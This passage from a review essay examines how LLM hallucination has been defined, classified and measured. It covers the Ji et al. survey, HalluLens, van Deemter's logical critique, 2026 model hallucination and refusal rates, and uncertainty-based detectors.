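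This account faces several objections. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, notes that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala has no standard of truth beyond the training documents. If a model learned from Wikipedia, even a true statement would count as a hallucination if it were absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 paper defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, but its proof assumes that statements are already divided into valid ones and errors.

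The proof also covers only base models, while the models people use have had a lot of further training. For those, the explanation is based on incentives, and the paper reports no experiment in which changing the grading made a model hallucinate less. The argument that guessing raises scores on these tests is sound, but it leaves open how much of the hallucination in released models comes from that incentive, especially since companies can also train and test for honesty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme ignores the severity of errors, and that it suits single factual questions better than long answers, where one false detail would make a whole biography count as an error.

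"Why Language Models Hallucinate" accepts that retrieval reduces hallucination, citing studies from 2020 to 2025. But when a search finds nothing useful, the usual grading still rewards the model for guessing.

### Which of the survey's causes still apply?

Parametric knowledge, which is what a model learned in training, matters even more now because a chatbot often has no other source. Bad data also still matters. Base models learn from running text, which has no source-reference pairs to diverge, but they do repeat falsehoods in that text. A problem similar to divergence returns when companies fine-tune a model on example answers containing facts it didn't learn earlier. According to Kalai and colleagues, Gekhman and colleagues found that this kind of fine-tuning can reduce hallucination at first and then increase it.

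Weak encoding also persists. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten trials, although the correct answer is one. This is partly because the model receives the word in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and got it right. Retrieval would help little here, since no fact is missing.

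The case for exposure bias and random sampling as causes is weaker. Both still appear in a 2025 list of causes by Sun and colleagues, which Kalai and colleagues cite. But the birthday argument doesn't depend on either, and later training can reduce the effect of sampling. Ji and colleagues report that Llama 2's developers found that, after several rounds of training on human feedback, the model kept giving the same answer to factual questions even when they turned up the randomness, though its answers to creative prompts still varied.

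### Hallucination rates in 2026

A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without a refusal rate, because a model can hallucinate less by declining more questions. Companies don't always publish both. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it gave the model's hallucination rate on an internal test as 4.2%, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the figures changed to 2% and 9.4% later that day and were back at their original values by the following evening. OpenAI said that most of its evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run, which is a large uncertainty for a rate as low as Astra's. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card barely described the test and didn't give the number of questions. The article gives no refusal rate, so Astra's lower hallucination rate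 could come from more knowledge, more caution or both.

OpenAI also tested Astra on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models, and found that it made substantially fewer errors than Sol. The company warns that error rates on such difficult conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. The selection may also favour Astra, since older models had already failed in these conversations.

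*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview correctly answered 60.1% of a set of hard factual questions, compared with about 41% for Claude Opus 4.6. On another test, SimpleQA Verified, Mythos Preview scored 70.2% and Opus 4.6 scored about 46%. These are large gains in knowledge, but Mythos Preview's other 39.9% of answers to the hard questions could be errors, refusals or a mixture.

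Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, compares how often models decline to answer. When asked to answer factual questions from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. A test that counted only correct answers would have shown an improvement.

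## How has the definition been used and changed since?

The website Awesome LLM Papers lists 1,780 citations for the survey by Ji and colleagues. This number is only a rough guide, because the site doesn't give the date or source index of the count, and indexes count citations differently.

Several of the citing papers use the survey for its definition or its two categories. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), a study of how warnings affect people's reactions to hallucinated answers, quotes the definition and the survey's description of it as "the most inclusive and standard". *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) takes its definition of hallucination in traditional text generation from the survey. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026), a paper on models that design software diagrams, cites the survey for the distinction between intrinsic and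 extrinsic hallucination. These few examples are not enough to tell how the other citing papers use the survey.

The definition also changes as people repeat it. The paper on software diagrams describes hallucination as output that is missing from the source or factually incorrect, but the survey's general definition doesn't mention factual accuracy.

### What if there is no source?

The definition requires a source, but a chatbot often has none. If someone asks who won a football match, the only input is the question, which doesn't support any answer. Under a literal reading of the 2023 definition, even the correct answer would be an extrinsic hallucination.

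Ji and colleagues dealt with this in the section they added in 2024. For large language models, they count a departure from either the input or world knowledge as hallucination, so only a wrong answer about the match is now a hallucination. But this blurs the line they drew earlier in the article between faithfulness and factuality, and they don't say what to call a statement that is true but missing from the input.

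*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), by Lei Huang and colleagues, distinguishes the two problems but calls both hallucination. A factuality hallucination either contradicts a real-world fact or fabricates one. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions or the text the user supplied, or contradicts itself. Later reviews such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) use the same two headings.

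Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, which they first posted in 2023, classify a hallucination by what it conflicts with:

- **The input.** A user asks for a summary of a text about "my friend Hill", and the model calls him Lucas.
- **The context**, meaning what the model itself wrote earlier. An answer about the head of the NBA starts with Adam Silver and then switches to Stern, his predecessor.
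- **The facts.** A model names Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II of Portugal, when his mother was Dulce of Barcelona.

They also treat anything unverifiable as fact-conflicting, because they want a clear standard. They admit that this is debatable, since an idea for a research paper can't be verified but may still be good.

In April 2025, Bang and colleagues proposed a fourth answer with the HalluLens benchmark, which Bang and Ji led as interns at Meta. They kept the survey's terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefined them. In HalluLens, an intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the model's training data. They treat whether a statement is true as a separate question, which they call factuality.

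They separate hallucination from factuality because a developer can't tell from a combined score which of the two has improved. A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer when its confidence is low, but it still lacks the fact it needed. Retrieval can supply that fact, so it helps with factuality.

### Four cases under four definitions

The definitions disagree about quite ordinary cases. Suppose that:

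1. A model summarizes the survey's vaccine passage and adds that China has started clinical trials. This is true, but the passage doesn't mention China.
2. In December 2024, someone asks when the latest Summer Olympics took place. The model's training data ends in September 2023, and it answers with the Tokyo games of 2021. The right answer is Paris, 2024.
3. Someone asks about a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. No such shop exists, but the model praises its collection of novels.
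4. Someone asks for a private person's phone number, and the model gives the real one, which it memorized in training.

| Case | Survey's 2024 section | Factuality or faithfulness | Conflict with input, context or fact | HalluLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine trials | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, faithfulness | Yes, input | Yes, intrinsic |
| Outdated Olympics | Yes | Yes, factuality | Yes, fact | No |
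| Invented bookstore | Yes | Yes, factuality | Yes, fact | Yes, extrinsic |
| Real phone number | Yes, by the survey's introduction | No | Only if nobody can verify it | No |

Bang and colleagues discuss the Olympics and bookstore examples, and Ji and colleagues discuss the vaccine trial and phone number examples. The other entries come from applying each definition as written, and some are debatable.

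Only the bookstore example gets much the same treatment under all four definitions. The vaccine sentence counts as a hallucination under each of them, but its category changes. It is the survey's standard example of an extrinsic hallucination, but it is intrinsic in HalluLens, where that category includes any text the input doesn't support, even if it contradicts nothing. If the training data had no news of Chinese trials either, the sentence would fit both HalluLens categories. In a similar case, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan his mentor had returned to. The model named Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs never mention, and Zhang and colleagues call this a clear conflict with the input.

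So translating one set of terms into another is risky. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) pairs intrinsic with faithfulness hallucination, and extrinsic with factuality hallucination. This pairing fits the bookstore example but not the vaccine sentence, which is extrinsic in the survey's sense even though it is factual.

The clearest reversal concerns a phone number that a model leaks from its training data. The survey counts it as a hallucination, but under the HalluLens definition it can't be one, because it matches the training data exactly. The newer classification seems better, because the leak is a privacy problem that arises from the number being correct.

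HalluLens, by Bang and colleagues, criticizes Lei Huang's group and Zhang's group for stretching the definition to cover errors about the world. But the survey's own 2024 section, on which Bang, Ji and the senior researcher Pascale Fung are all named as authors, had already done this. HalluLens also cites the survey for the idea that hallucination is measured against everything the model had access to, including its training data, although the phone number example shows that the survey measured it against the input alone. HalluLens is therefore better understood as a change of position than as a return to the original definition.

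### How does HalluLens test for hallucination?

HalluLens has three new tests for extrinsic hallucination as it defines the term. A program writes fresh questions for each evaluation, so models can't memorize them.

PreciseWikiQA uses 5,000 short factual questions, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. The questions come from good-quality Wikipedia pages, drawn in equal numbers from ten levels of difficulty. A language model writes each question from one section of a page, then writes the answer separately. Bang and colleagues checked a subset of these answers and found that 97.2% were correct. Another model marks the responses, and its judgments of correctness were accurate about 96% of the time.

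In LongWiki, models must write at least a paragraph, for instance on the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. Like FActScore, it checks each claim in the response against Wikipedia, but it also counts supported claims towards a quota of 32, so that a very short response can't score well. GPT-4o did best, with Wikipedia supporting 71% of its claims, and Mistral Nemo did worst, with 38%.

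NonExistentRefusal is a test made up of questions about things that don't exist, such as the Storyhouse bookstore or an animal called "Penapis lusitanica". A model passes by replying that it doesn't know of them. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three small models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. The models answered as if the things existed in 83% to 96% of cases. These models are old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

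The PreciseWikiQA results, also for models that are now out of date, include refusal rates. GPT-4o refused 4.13% of the questions and erred in 45.15% of its attempts, so it answered 52.59% of all questions correctly. Llama 3.1 405B refused 56.77% and erred in 26.84% of its attempts, which left 31.62% correct. Here are those two models and two smaller ones, with each figure as a share of all questions:

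| Model | Refused | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 11.6% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9% | 73.4% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 8.2% | 8.7% |

Whether Llama or GPT-4o is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty equals the credit for a right answer, Llama scores 20 points and GPT-4o scores 9. GPT-4o scores higher only if the penalty is less than about two thirds of the credit. The two small models have similar amounts of knowledge, but Qwen gave nine times as many wrong answers as the other.

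### Can Wikipedia stand in for the training data?

Outsiders usually can't inspect a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia in its place, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. That assumption is reasonable, but using Wikipedia doesn't fully satisfy their definition.

Under that definition, a statement isn't a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. If Wikipedia gives one date for a battle and a history website in the training data gives another, a model that repeats the second date hasn't hallucinated, but PreciseWikiQA would still mark the answer wrong. LongWiki can also mark true details wrong when a model learned them from a book. Wikipedia also changes, so the version a model trained on may differ from the one in the test.

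In practice, the two Wikipedia tests mark answers much as a factuality test does, by comparing them with a trusted reference. But the questions in HalluLens are meant to cover only what a model has had the chance to learn. A wrong answer is therefore more likely to reflect a failure of the model than a gap in its training data, though this doesn't establish that the answer conflicts with everything in that data.

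NonExistentRefusal avoids most of these difficulties. If a bookstore has never existed, no training data should mention it, and nobody has to inspect the data to know that.

### A logician's objection

van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, argues that the original categories are too coarse even when there is a clear source. His example is a system that has to turn a short database entry into a sentence. The entry says that a restaurant is Italian and cheap.

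He asks whether each output follows from the input and whether the input follows from the output. If neither follows from the other, he also asks whether they contradict each other.

| Output | Follows from the input? | Input follows from it? | Van Deemter's verdict | Survey's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An affordable Italian restaurant | Yes | Yes | Well matched | None |
| An Italian restaurant | Yes | No | Too weak | None |
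| An affordable veggie Italian restaurant | No | Yes | Too strong | Extrinsic |
| A veggie restaurant | No | No | Independent | Extrinsic |
| An affordable Norwegian restaurant | No | No | Contradictory | Intrinsic |

The survey puts both vegetarian outputs in the same category, although one of them also omits all the information from the database. It has no category for the second row, where the system leaves out the price. Ji and colleagues could reply that they set out to classify hallucinations, and an omission isn't one. But an omission can mislead people just as badly. Van Deemter mentions a weather forecast that leaves out a hurricane, which will lead listeners to conclude that none is coming.

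He acknowledges that his scheme has limits. It puts "The cat is on the mat" in the same category as "a veggie restaurant", because logic alone can't show that the cat sentence is off the subject. A program that takes words literally might flag "wall-to-wall sunshine" because the weather data doesn't include walls. The second question also needs adjusting for summaries, which are supposed to leave things out.

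Van Deemter argues that if we treated all the training data as the input for a chatbot with no source, nothing would be a hallucination. The training data contradicts itself, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so every possible answer would follow from the data. He made this point more than a year before HalluLens appeared.

Bang and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting support from any part of the data, but under their definition a model that repeats a hoax from one web page is not hallucinating, only making a factual error. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) is too strict in another way, because it counts even a true statement as a hallucination if no single item in the training data supports it. Suppose one document says that Anna is Ben's mother, and another says that Ben is Clara's father. A model that works out that Anna is Clara's grandmother would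 be hallucinating by this rule, because neither document alone supports the conclusion.

### Is "hallucination" the right word?

The word "hallucination" is open to objection because a person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, while a model that invents a bookstore hasn't misperceived anything. "Confabulation", the psychological term for filling gaps in memory with invented details, seems closer, and Bang and colleagues use the verb "confabulate" for exactly this case. It fits less well when a model miscopies a date from an article in its input, since no memory is missing. Ji and colleagues defend "hallucination" on the grounds that the text seems real, which fairly describes the reader's experience but doesn't explain what went wrong in the model.

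Another objection is that the word suggests a harmful falsehood, while the survey applies it to true and sometimes useful additions. A technical term can differ from its everyday meaning if everyone agrees on the technical one, but Schmidtova and colleagues found no such agreement on hallucination in their review of 64 studies. Van Deemter mostly writes about "veracity" instead, meaning the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth, which has the advantage of covering omissions.

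### Do the two types need different detectors?

Ji and colleagues asked for metrics that separate intrinsic from extrinsic hallucination. Agnimo and colleagues provided some evidence on whether the distinction matters for detection. They tested 46 ways of measuring a model's uncertainty to see whether models are less certain when they hallucinate.

They used the HalluLens definitions. For intrinsic hallucination, they used RAGTruth, a set of summaries and other responses to supplied texts in which human annotators had marked the unsupported parts. For extrinsic hallucination, they used the three HalluLens tests. Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models each produced about 2,000 responses per dataset.

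The score is the probability that a measure gives a bad response a higher uncertainty than a good one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. These are averages over the three models:

| Measure | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole response | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Probability, ignoring changes of wording | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
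| Similarity in meaning between repeated samples | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Attention inside the model | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Length of the response | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

The bottom row is response length, which Agnimo and colleagues included as a baseline, not as a measure of uncertainty. On RAGTruth, it did as well as the attention measure. Longer responses have more room for errors, and for the larger Llama model, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth.

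No measure worked well on every dataset. Comparing repeated samples was the best of these on short factual questions but did worse than chance on RAGTruth and on questions about nonexistent things. When Agnimo and colleagues ranked all the measures on each dataset, the rankings had little in common across datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.09 to 0.13.

The task seems to affect the scores more than whether the hallucination is intrinsic or extrinsic. Scores differ sharply among the three extrinsic tests. In four of the five rows, the score on RAGTruth is within 0.03 of the score on NonExistentRefusal, although HalluLens classes one as intrinsic and the other as extrinsic. The results therefore may not show that the two types need different detectors.

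RAGTruth can also be used to test the survey's original split, because its annotators recorded whether each error contradicted the supplied text or merely had no basis in it. At least for these small, older models, the detection measures ranked in a very similar order for both kinds of error.
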